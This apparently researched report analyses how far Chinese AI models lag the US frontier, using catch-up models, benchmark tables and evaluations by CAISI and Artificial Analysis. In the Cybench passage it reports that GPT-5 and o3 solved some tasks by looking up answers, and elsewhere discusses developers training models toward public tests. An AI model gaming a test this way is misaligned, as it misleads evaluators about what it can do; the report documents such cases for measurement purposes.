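| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 8.4 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 7.9 months |

After GPT-4, the waits vary between four and nine months without a consistent direction. The last three get shorter, but only by a month and a half in total, which is within the margin of error. The wait for o3 is 9.4 months if Kimi K2.5 is the first model to match it. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 (145.1 to 154.6) in Epoch AI's table, and o3 scored 147.3 (144.2 to 154.3). If a difference of less than a point counts as a tie, DeepSeek-V3.2 had already matched o3 on 1 December 2025, and the wait falls to 7.5 months.

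This is probably the best support for the steady-lag view, since it applies one rule to one index and includes models released as late as July 2026. It also suggests that the lag most relevant to policy is near the top of the usual estimates. Each wait is a completed forward-looking lag. For example, Chinese developers took 8.4 months to pass GPT-5 after OpenAI released it. The backward-looking figures of about five months for Kimi K2.6 and K3 are shorter because they start from a Chinese release. scaling01's forecast that Moonshot and Z.ai would match Claude Mythos Preview after nearly nine months is in line with the recent waits.

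A prediction by Elon Musk is also consistent with a lag of several months. After Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, he wrote that he expected China to match the current frontier by early 2027, roughly seven to nine months later. Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder, replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times. The same article reported that Chinese developers had been pessimistic earlier in the year about outclassing American models before 2030.

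However, a steady lag on a public index may not mean a steady lag in ability. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that high scores on indices such as Artificial Analysis's directly affect Chinese developers' share prices and help them raise capital. Many AI companies also buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. A company that aims to match the published scores of US models will tend to do so on a fairly regular schedule, whether or not its models are equally good at everything else. Epoch AI warns that its own estimate may understate the gap because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading US companies don't always release their best models. Neither problem creates a false trend if it stays constant. But if Chinese developers have been getting better at preparing for public tests, a lag that seems steady could be growing.

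### Projections that the gap will close

Mozilla's fit to METR's data puts open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed ones, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of four months, but it also implies that the lag is shrinking. In the same fit, the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5, so open models would catch up if both rates continued.

If both growth rates hold, open models would draw level with closed models between late July and early December 2027 and then pull ahead. Open models double their horizon every 3.9 months and closed models every 5.5, so open models gain about 0.075 doublings a month. If the 4.4-month lag is the time since closed models were at the open models' present level, closed models have made 4.4/5.5 = 0.8 doublings since then, and open models need 0.8/0.075, or about 11 months, to catch up. If the lag is the time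 open models will take to reach the closed models' present level, they are 4.4/3.9 = 1.13 doublings behind and need about 15 months. Tom's Hardware's wording, that open models reach the closed models' horizon "about four months later", fits either meaning. Both estimates count from 1 September 2026, when Mozilla's data end.

This forecast depends almost entirely on the difference between two uncertain growth rates. If closed models double every four months, as scaling01 estimated, instead of every 5.5, open models would need more than 14 years to catch up, all else equal. Tom's Hardware gives no confidence intervals for Mozilla's doubling times, and even a small error in either would move the date by years.

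Extended backwards, the fit implies that open models were nine to 11 months behind in September 2025. That is at or above the top of AISI's range for that year, and far above Epoch AI's average of 3.5 months for the period up to October 2025. The three measures cover different tasks, so they needn't agree exactly, but a fit that is off by several months for the recent past is a poor guide to the end of 2027.

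Mozilla also has an interest in the result because it campaigns for open models. Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, described the report as partly advocacy. When Mozilla published the first edition in July 2026, it announced that open models were "no longer playing catch-up" because the performance gap had narrowed to 3%. Two months later, its own METR fit still put open models more than four months behind. That lag applies only to models running on commercial servers. On the hardware chart in Mozilla's report, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 52.6, 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 40, 23 points below. Most people who download an open-weight model to run themselves are therefore using one that is more than 4.4 months behind.

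Doubleword's blog post *Prediction* (mid-2026) tried the same kind of extrapolation with a simpler method. It plotted how long open models had taken to reach each level of the Artificial Analysis index, drew a straight line through the lags since the summer of 2024, and found that the line reached zero around 3 December 2026. The post isn't entirely serious, but it makes the common mistake of treating a single drop as a permanent trend, which must eventually put open models ahead. In yaroslavvb's series on the same index, the lag stayed at roughly two to three and a half months after the early drop.

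By mid-September, less than three months before Doubleword's date, Artificial Analysis had revised its index. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 on the new version and Kimi K3 scored 44, Tom's Hardware reported. Two weeks earlier, Mozilla's data from the older version had shown K3 only two points behind Claude Fable 5.

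## The view that leads widen

The ECI shows no clear rise in China's lag up to July 2026. People who expect leads to widen are mostly forecasting that AI research will soon speed up, and that it will speed up most for whoever is already ahead. Some Chinese developers have also worried about a widening gap. Tang Jie of Z.ai said earlier in 2026 that the gap might be "actually widening", according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In June, he told Musk that China would soon reach the current frontier. The two remarks are compatible, since a follower can reach today's frontier quickly while the leader moves further ahead.

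### How one lead could produce the next

In January 2025 Amodei argued that if export controls kept China from getting millions of chips, a temporary US lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can help make smarter ones. 404 Media quoted the passage in *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had similarly expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. He wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", because two sides in a tight race would both abandon caution.

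The fullest version of the argument is in Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026. It first argues that US companies have a "colossal capital advantage from revenues and financing" over Chinese ones. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, adds that revenue also pays for the high salaries and plentiful computing power that draw AI engineers to the US, many of them from China. Qian notes that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. She puts Chinese salaries at roughly an eighth of those at US laboratories. Epoch AI finds a smaller difference for junior researchers, who earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek after adjusting for prices.

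Money also buys computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. But AI companies aren't yet profitable, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to research costs, so this part of the cycle lasts only as long as investors are willing to cover the losses.

Computing power speeds up research. Developers spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, and a company that can run more experiments should find more improvements. Anthropic concludes that an advantage in computing power "compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead in AI itself".

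The newest part of the argument is that AI models now do some of the research. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. A company with better models and more chips can run more and better automated researchers. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap even if the ratio of computing power between the two countries stayed the same, although in April it judged the gains so far to be "maybe noticeable but not game-changing".

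Most of this cycle was already running while the lag held steady in 2024 and 2025. US companies had more money, chips and experiments throughout, which may have kept the US ahead but did not visibly lengthen its lead. Epoch AI tentatively suggests this is because the gap in computing power hasn't changed much either. The case for widening therefore depends on a change since then, whether a larger gap in computing power, less copying, or a real contribution from AI researchers.

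The cycle also helps followers, because a company earns revenue by selling access to its best model, and followers with access can train on its outputs. Anthropic says Chinese developers also use US models to speed up their own AI research. A company can avoid this by keeping its best model private, but then it gives up the revenue.

Competition among US companies is further evidence against strong compounding so far. If having the best model made a company progress much faster than its rivals, the leading company should have pulled away, but different companies kept taking the top place on the ECI. This is weaker evidence about countries, because ideas and staff probably move more easily between US companies than from the US to China.

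Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* makes a related argument about whole economies. Two countries growing at the same constant percentage rate keep their relative sizes, but if advanced AI keeps accelerating growth, the country that started earlier gets relatively larger every year, even if the other stays the same number of years behind. Forethought concludes that the leading country could outproduce the rest of the world combined, though only if it was trying hard to do so.

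### A model of the growing gap

The equation used above for a steady lag, dG/dt = g − f − sG, can also describe compounding. G is again the gap, g the leader's progress, f the follower's own progress and s the strength of spillover. This form of catch-up comes from economics, where Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps in 1966 modelled the technology in use as improving faster the further it was behind the best available. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies a similar idea to two AI developers, with knowledge flowing from the leader to the follower until the follower overtakes.

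If g is 15, f is 6 and s is 1, the gap settles at (15 − 6)/1 = 9 points, or about seven months at the leader's pace. That is close to the average gap of 8 points that Epoch AI measured for open models, and to the seven-month average for Chinese ones. But these numbers are only an illustration, and others fit equally well. If the follower were stronger but had less to copy, with f at 10.5 and s at 0.5, the gap would also settle at 9 points. A steady past lag therefore can't show how much of the follower's progress came from copying.

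To add compounding, suppose that each point of lead makes the leader faster by a points a year:

dG/dt = g + aG − f − sG = (g − f) − (s − a)G

If a is less than s, the gap settles at (g − f)/(s − a). Otherwise, it grows without limit. The table uses g = 15 and f = 6.

| Spillover (s) | Compounding (a) | Gap in points | Backward-looking lag | How long the leader could stop and stay ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
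| 1 | 0 | 9 | 7 months | 11 months |
| 0.5 | 0 | 18 | 14 months | 22 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 9 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 1 | grows without limit | approaches 12 months | keeps growing |
| 1 | 2 | grows without limit | approaches 8 months | keeps growing |

The last column uses a distinction from *Agreements Have a Clock* between the lag and the number of months the leader could halt and still be ahead. In this model, the follower catches a stopped leader in ln(1 + sG/f)/s years. This is longer than the lag because the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. Qian quotes Amodei as wanting the US lead to be "as large as possible" so that there is room to slow down. On these numbers, a seven-month lag would leave room for an 11-month halt. The larger f is, the shorter that halt would be.

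Halving spillover or adding moderate compounding doubles the gap to 18 points. Halving spillover also doubles the lag, to 14 months, but compounding raises it only to nine because the leader then advances faster, at 24 points a year.

Even when the gap in points grows forever, the lead in months widens somewhat and then levels off. Spillover grows with the gap, so the follower also accelerates and stays within about a year of the leader. The lead could still be decisive, because each month would contain more progress than the last.

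That result assumes that the follower can absorb the same share of the gap however large it gets. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* disputes this, arguing that leaks, spying and the spread of technology happen at an ordinary human pace, so a leader that AI made 100 times faster wouldn't leak its secrets 100 times faster. Suppose spillover could add at most 9 points a year, the amount in the table's first row. With a at 0.5, the lag would reach 12 months after two years and about 22 months after four, and keep growing. So whether a lead can widen indefinitely in months depends on whether copying can speed up with the frontier.

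### The size of f, s and a

People who disagree about whether the lead will widen mostly disagree about these three numbers, and none of them is well measured.

There is little reason to think that companies with less computing power will find new methods faster than those with more, and Epoch AI thinks the opposite is more likely. Chinese developers have produced important methods of their own, and having few chips encourages them to be efficient. But OpenAI and Google developed scaling laws, reasoning models and the modern form of large language models.

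The most direct estimate of s comes from *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), which compares how far each of 12 developers trailed its best rival in each task category with how much it improved at its next release. Developers improved more where they had been further behind, with a coefficient of 0.48. If that means a release closes about half of a gap, two releases a year would give an s of roughly 1.3.

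This estimate probably overstates spillover. Developers may work hardest on their weakest areas without copying anyone, and a score that was low by chance will tend to rise at the next release anyway. The effect was also larger for models with lower starting scores, so a developer already close to the frontier should expect a smaller effect.

Copying also takes time. Epoch AI points out that even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need a new training run, perhaps three months long, while the leader kept improving. US companies can also learn from published Chinese models and papers, which raises g.

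The least certain number is *a*. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a single developer whose AI helps with its own research, and identifies several things that weaken the effect: only part of the gain may survive the whole development process, the gain takes time to arrive, and further improvements become harder to find as the frontier advances. An AI that makes individual research tasks much faster could therefore speed up overall progress by far less.

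In a contest between two developers, a is even smaller, because it includes only the extra speed that comes from being ahead. If a Chinese developer's models are five months older than the best US ones but nearly as useful for research, both sides speed up and the lead widens little. An overall acceleration, such as the one Amodei describes, therefore does not show that a is large.

Anthropic's forecast doesn't depend on a large value of *a*. Anthropic says in its policy paper that the US and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028 if they tighten export controls and stop Chinese developers from distilling US models. In its optimistic scenario, China doesn't match the US models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic doesn't derive this range, but the illustrative model gives a similar one. Even without compounding, a seven-month lag in mid-2026 would grow to just under 12 months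 by mid-2028 if spillover were halved, and to almost 22 months if it ended.

Even a complete end to spillover would leave the stronger follower, for which f is 10.5, only about 14 months behind. Anthropic's range is thus plausible if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying and governments can stop most of it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in persuading governments to try to stop the copying, since its own models are among those being copied.

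### Models that outsiders can't test

Public scores may understate the US lead because the best US models are not always public. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview. Scaling01 notes that, according to the model's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic's employees had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026. Selected partners received it six weeks later, on 7 April. Anthropic released a model of about the same ability, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, three and a half months after the employees' access began. Both delays are uncertain because the February version may not have been the one Anthropic launched.

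A company can also release a model but restrict some of its abilities. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. Some models may never reach the public in their strongest form. For example, scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. scaling01 also suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models in mid-2026 because the legal position on releasing them was unclear, but offers no direct evidence.

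Including one restricted model, Mythos Preview, greatly changes the apparent trend. With it, scaling01 finds that Anthropic's scores were rising by 25 ECI points a year, compared with 16.2 for Z.ai, 14.3 for OpenAI and 13.8 for Moonshot. Without it, Anthropic's rate falls to 18.1. Anthropic is the fastest in both cases, but its advantage over Z.ai shrinks from almost 9 points a year to about 2.

However, Chinese developers have unreleased models too, and outsiders know even less about those. What matters for the lag is the difference between the two sides' delays:

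true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

If US companies use a model for six weeks before launch and Chinese companies release theirs immediately, a public lag of five months means an actual lag of about six and a half. If both wait six weeks, the public figure is correct. scaling01's comparison gives no Chinese equivalent of the six-week figure for Mythos Preview. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the US could add about a month to the lag, a modest correction.

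Anthropic says that Chinese developers are moving away from open-weight releases and now keep their best models proprietary. Outsiders can still test a proprietary model if its developer sells access, as Alibaba does with Qwen 4. They can't test a secret model, so public scores can't rule out that Chinese or American developers have one.

A constant release delay doesn't affect the trend, so public scores would hide a widening lead only if US companies were holding models back for longer than they used to, relative to Chinese ones. The staged release of Mythos Preview suggests this may have started in 2026, but a single model is weak evidence of a trend. Holding models back could also help widen the lead, since followers can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use.

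### Forecasts of eight to 12 months

The table gives scaling01's July 2026 forecasts for matching Mythos Preview in full, with their intervals.

| Trend | Date of matching Mythos Preview | Months after 7 April 2026 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 | 7.1 to 10.6 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 | 6.6 to 12.5 |
| All Chinese frontier models | 7 March 2027 | 11.0 | 8.7 to 14.4 |

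Counting from February, when Anthropic's employees first had access, would add 1.4 months to each, for a range of 10 to just over 12 months.

The intervals are too narrow, at least for China as a whole, because scaling01 treated Mythos Preview's score as known. scaling01 had estimated it from Anthropic's own version of the index, at 161 with a range of 158 to 166. At Moonshot's pace, a score at the bottom of that range would make the date about two and a half months earlier, and one at the top would make it more than four months later. The single-company trends may also overstate China's future progress, since Moonshot and Z.ai were its two fastest-improving developers and may not keep up that pace.

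Even if they are accurate, most of these forecasts don't imply a wider lead, because the waits for Moonshot and Z.ai are similar to recent ones. Only the 11-month forecast would mean a clear increase.

The same is true of a gloomier estimate for China from late November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could grow from between three and six months to as much as nine, because the US had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and US developers had improved their defences against distillation. It also cited Artificial Analysis's latest index, which scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. The article gives no method for the nine-month figure, which is slightly less than the 9.4 months Chinese developers took to pass o3. But both of its reasons are new, and in the model above they would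 reduce f and s.

The models released in the summer of 2026 will provide a better test, because Amodei thinks AI research began to accelerate then. If no Chinese model has matched Claude Fable 5 on the ECI by late March 2027, the wait for a match will be the longest since GPT-4. One long wait could be due to chance in the timing of releases, but several in a row would be the first good evidence that the lead, measured in months, is widening.

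## How the choice of benchmark changes the measured gap

DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about two or eight months behind the US frontier, depending on the tests. CAISI published both estimates on 1 May. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, CAISI judged V4 Pro about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's own tests, it was closest to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. DeepSeek itself claimed a lag of three to six months. The six-month difference between CAISI's estimates is about as large as the entire fall in the lag in yaroslavvb's series from late 2024 to mid-2026, so a change of tests can easily be mistaken for a change in the lag.

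### DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests

CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five domains and says it committed to the suite in advance, so it could not pick tests by their results. It fitted an item response model that weighted the domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. On the model's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. To estimate the lag in months, CAISI plotted V4 Pro on a chart of 35 models, based on 16 benchmarks, with a trend line for each country.

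| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro | V4 Pro behind GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated) | 39 points |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% | 7 |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% | 34 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% | 5 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% | 6 |
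| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% | 33 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% | 0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% | 3 |

GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by an average of 4 points on the six public tests of science, mathematics and coding, and by 35 on the other three, ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles. Its owner, the ARC Prize Foundation, keeps this set from the public, although a few outside parties may have seen it. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, in which a model rewrites command-line tools in a different programming language. CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 difficult hacking challenges that CAISI took from a platform run by Arizona State University, so it is not a true held-out test.

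In CAISI's own runs of the six public tests, V4 Pro averages 88% and Opus 4.6, a US model from early February, averages 87%. This puts V4 Pro about two and a half months behind, which is close to what DeepSeek's figures imply. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek seems to have reported its scores honestly, and the six extra months come from the tests it left out.

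The measured gap also depends partly on how CAISI weights the tests. ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond are each the only test in their domain, so the three tests with large gaps carry half the total weight. V4 Pro is on average 20 points behind GPT-5.5 with CAISI's weights, and would be 14 points behind if all nine tests counted equally.

### Easy tests, familiar tests and narrow models

Some gaps are small because the tests have become too easy. On the mathematics contest SMT 2025, GPT-5.5 scored 99% and V4 Pro scored 96%. The gap is only 3 points, but GPT-5.5's odds of a correct answer (99 to 1) are about four times V4 Pro's (24 to 1). The odds also differ by a factor of about four on ARC-AGI-2, where the scores are 79% and 46%, a gap of 33 points. The SMT 2025 estimate is fragile, though, because a score of 99% depends on very few wrong answers.

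Saturation explains the science and coding results less well. GPT-5.5 scored 79% on both FrontierScience and ARC-AGI-2, but V4 Pro trailed it by 5 points on FrontierScience and 33 on ARC-AGI-2. All four models score close together on FrontierScience. It mixes olympiad problems with PhD-level research problems, and perhaps all four solve most of the olympiad problems and fail on much the same research problems. Faulty marking can also narrow the measured gap, because it lowers the highest score a good model can reach.

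In CAISI's software tests, the Chinese model V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 16 points behind on the private PortBench. This looks like what Interconnects calls "benchmaxxing", which means focusing a model on the test sets so much that its real performance differs meaningfully from its scores. Many people suspect Chinese developers of doing this. However, the same pattern appears between two models from one American company, OpenAI. GPT-5.4 mini trails GPT-5.5 by 8 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 37 on PortBench. Either OpenAI also trained its small model towards the public test, or PortBench is better at telling strong coding models from weak ones.

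Opus 4.6 is a more useful comparison than either OpenAI model because it was level with V4 Pro on the public tests. On the other three tests, Opus 4.6 was 16 points ahead, although the two models should have been roughly level if the public tests measured general ability equally well for both. Training towards the public tests could produce this difference, but so could a real difference in strengths. Three of the six public tests are mathematics contests, and V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three.

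Interconnects gives more weight to that second possibility for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In its view, Z.ai cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, but the published scores are real. Z.ai can concentrate on the most valuable uses, mainly coding, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to support large businesses with many different uses. Z.ai's flagship models have also been text-only, so it has one less skill to train. Interconnects also reports that American data companies are selling training environments (simulated workspaces where a model practises tasks) to Chinese developers, so models from both countries may be practising on much the same tasks.

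The scores in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* fit this account. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further, which raised its score on the Artificial Analysis index from 53 to 60 within about two months. But GLM-5.3 answered only 34% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, well below other top models. Training on agentic tasks adds little factual knowledge, so a model improved this way should look strongest on benchmarks that test the skills its developer focused on.

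An earlier government evaluation also suggests that the type of task affects the measured gap, whether or not the test is secret. CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025. It trailed GPT-5, which was three months older, by an average of 3 points on knowledge and science tests, 3 in mathematics, 7 in software engineering and 24 in cyber. It led the still older Claude Opus 4 by 11 and 18 points on the two mathematics contests, but trailed it by 7 and 16 points on the two cyber tests.

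The largest gap was on Cybench, where K2 Thinking scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Cybench is a public test, and solutions to some of its 40 tasks are online. In a separate check for cheating, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench task by looking up an answer, one such case for OpenAI's o3, and none for the other models it checked, including two versions of DeepSeek-R1. Public tests can therefore inflate American models' scores too, but three tasks would account for at most 7.5 points of GPT-5's 33.5-point lead.

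### Objections to CAISI's result

Outsiders can't check PortBench, because its tasks are secret and CAISI has promised but not yet published a detailed description. The secrecy keeps developers from training on the tasks. The conclusion holds without PortBench, since V4 Pro is still 36 points behind GPT-5.5 on the other two hard tests, one of which the ARC Prize Foundation created, not the US government.

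V4 Pro's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond is weaker evidence, because CAISI ran only a subset of the challenges and used its statistical model to estimate the rest. Leaving this test out reduces the average gap on the hard tests only from 35 points to 34. But it is the only cyber test in the suite, so a fifth of the overall result depends on an estimated score. Without the cyber domain, V4 Pro's average gap falls from 20 points to 15, and the lag would probably be shorter than eight months.

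CAISI also capped the text a model could process and produce per task, at a million weighted tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified. It used equal budgets to make scores comparable, but a cheap model might do better with a larger budget, which its users could afford. If the caps had been the main cause of V4 Pro's poor results, it should have done badly on SWE-Bench Verified, which had the lowest cap, but it was only 7 points behind there. A comparison at equal cost would still be useful because it would show what a customer gets for the same money.

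The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI, a US agency, probably has a political agenda. It contrasts CAISI's chart, where the gap appears to widen, with the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap had stayed fairly constant. CAISI itself writes only that the US tends to lead by roughly eight months, which is close to Epoch AI's average of seven for Chinese models. It also published results that favour DeepSeek, such as near parity in mathematics and lower costs than GPT-5.4 mini on most tests. The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies more to CAISI's choice of domains and weights than to its scores. CAISI did select tests by result for one chart, which shows only those from the suite on which V4 Pro lags.

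### When Artificial Analysis changed its tests

The index that The Decoder preferred has since changed several times, and each change makes it possible to compare the same models on different tests. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.1.1 of its index with version 4.2 and, soon afterwards, version 4.3. The table shows seven models' scores before and after these changes. The older scores come from Artificial Analysis's announcement of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, except for Kimi K3's, which comes from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and those of GPT-5.6 Luna and an August update of V4 Pro, which come from the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The newer scores come from Artificial Analysis's announcement of version 4.3, except for Kimi K3's 44, which Tom's Hardware reported in September.

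| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Points behind Fable 5.1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | 3, then 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | 4, then 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | 5, then 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 44 | 6, then 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 53 | 36 | 13, then 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 | 14, then 15 |

Every score fell because the new tests are harder, but the two Chinese models' scores fell further. Kimi K3 lost 16 points and V4 Pro lost 17, while the five US models lost 12 to 14. V4 Pro had been one point ahead of Luna, the smaller version of GPT-5.6, and ended two points behind it. The changes are small, and rounding can move each one by about a point. The result is still informative because harder tests should spread all the models out, but the US models' distances from Fable 5.1 changed by only a point,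 compared with three or four for the Chinese models.

Artificial Analysis changed several parts of its index at once, so its results can't show how much each change affected the measured gap. In version 4.2, it dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated, added two tests of work with professional documents, and doubled the weight of private tests to 40% "to prevent gaming". One of the new tests was its own private test, AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects lasting several weeks. Version 4.3 raised the private share to 45% and replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder version 4.0. The Code, a newsletter that reproduced the announcement, noted that Terminal-Bench also had a new harness, the software through which a model acts on a computer.

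Removing GPQA Diamond, a saturated test, can't explain all of Kimi K3's extra loss. The test had counted for 6% of the index, so even a replacement on which the gap was 30 points wider would have widened the overall gap by less than two points. The greater weight of private tests may have contributed too. But Chinese models aren't always far behind on private tests. On AutomationBench-AA, which uses 657 private tasks in simulated business software, GLM-5.3 scored 62.2% in September and the leader, GPT-6 Astra, scored 68.5%.

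An earlier revision of the index suggests that including agentic tests affects the measured gap at least as much as keeping tests private. In June, Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.1, in which three agentic tests made up half of the index. None of the three was private. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) has a copy of the scores from nine days before the change. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost about 5 points, while the Chinese models lost more. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 7 or 8, MiniMax M3 lost 11, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 12. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also lost 11, falling from 57 to 46. The revision therefore penalised models that were weak at agentic work, and the Chinese models were mostly in that group.

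New public tests can also work somewhat like private ones at first, because developers haven't had time to prepare for them. When Terminal-Bench 4.0 joined the index in September, GPT-6 Astra led with 59.1%, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 52.0%. Less than two months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67.2% in Artificial Analysis's own run. We can't tell from the score alone whether Moonshot made its model much better at command-line work in general or trained it on tasks like those in the test.

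### The standings in late 2026

Reports from late 2026 give different figures for the latest gap on this index. On 27 November, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, a gap of 18 points. A week later, EconoTimes put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models.

Tom's Hardware and EconoTimes agree about the Chinese model, which EconoTimes scored at 46 to 47, but differ about the leader. EconoTimes's gap of 11 to 12 points implies a leading score of 57 to 59, well below Fable 5.2's 65, so it probably used standings from before Fable 5.2, even though its article is newer. It also says K3.1 Pro "at times ranked fourth overall", which suggests that it drew on several dates. The 18-point gap in Tom's Hardware is the better figure for the end of November because that article names both models and gives both scores.

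The gap between the top model and Moonshot's best had been much smaller in the summer, when Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) placed Kimi K3 within three points of first place.

| Date in 2026 | Index version | Top score | Moonshot's best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 4.1 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 57 (Kimi K3) | 3 |
| 1 September | 4.1.1 | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 60 (Kimi K3) | 6 |
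| September | 4.3 | 53 (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | 44 (Kimi K3) | 9 |
| 27 November | 5 | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 47 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 18 |

The sixfold increase across these four rows in four months reflects changes to the tests as well as the models, so it does not show that the lead widened sixfold. The gap doubled between July and September mainly because Anthropic released a better model. It then grew by half with the same two models, because Artificial Analysis changed the tests. By late November both the models and the tests had changed. Kimi K3's score rose from 57 to 60 without any change to the model. In August, Artificial Analysis had updated one test and replaced the AI systems that grade three others, although it said that most models' scores moved by less than a point.

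Artificial Analysis says version 5 of its index, from 27 October, was the first to consist mostly of private datasets. The index now gives a quarter of its weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Two of its nine tests are new to the index, one on changes to open-source software and one on scientific work through a command line. If the revision left Chinese models further behind at all, these two tests or the harder versions of existing ones are more likely causes than Omniscience. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models fell slightly further behind because of added tests such as Omniscience, but that test had been in the index since at least June, and its weight rose only from 12% to 15%, in September.

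### Small gaps and large ones

The next table compares results across tasks. The models and dates vary, so it shows only roughly where Chinese developers are close and where they aren't. Three of the comparisons use scores from the trailing model's developer or Arena's voters, and CAISI or Artificial Analysis measured the rest.

| Task | Models compared | Date | Chinese model's position |
|---|---|---|---|
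| Building web interfaces (Arena) | Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | Ahead |
| Finding software vulnerabilities (CyberGym, run by Z.ai) | GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos 5 | August 2026 | 0.7 points ahead |
| Contest mathematics (three tests) | V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 points behind |
| Science questions (two tests) | V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 5.5 points behind |
| Business software workflows (AutomationBench-AA) | GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 6 points behind |
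| Fixing known bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 7 points behind |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities (ExploitBench, reported by Z.ai) | GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos 5 | August 2026 | 24 points behind |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 33 points behind |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 34 points behind |
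| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 39 points behind |

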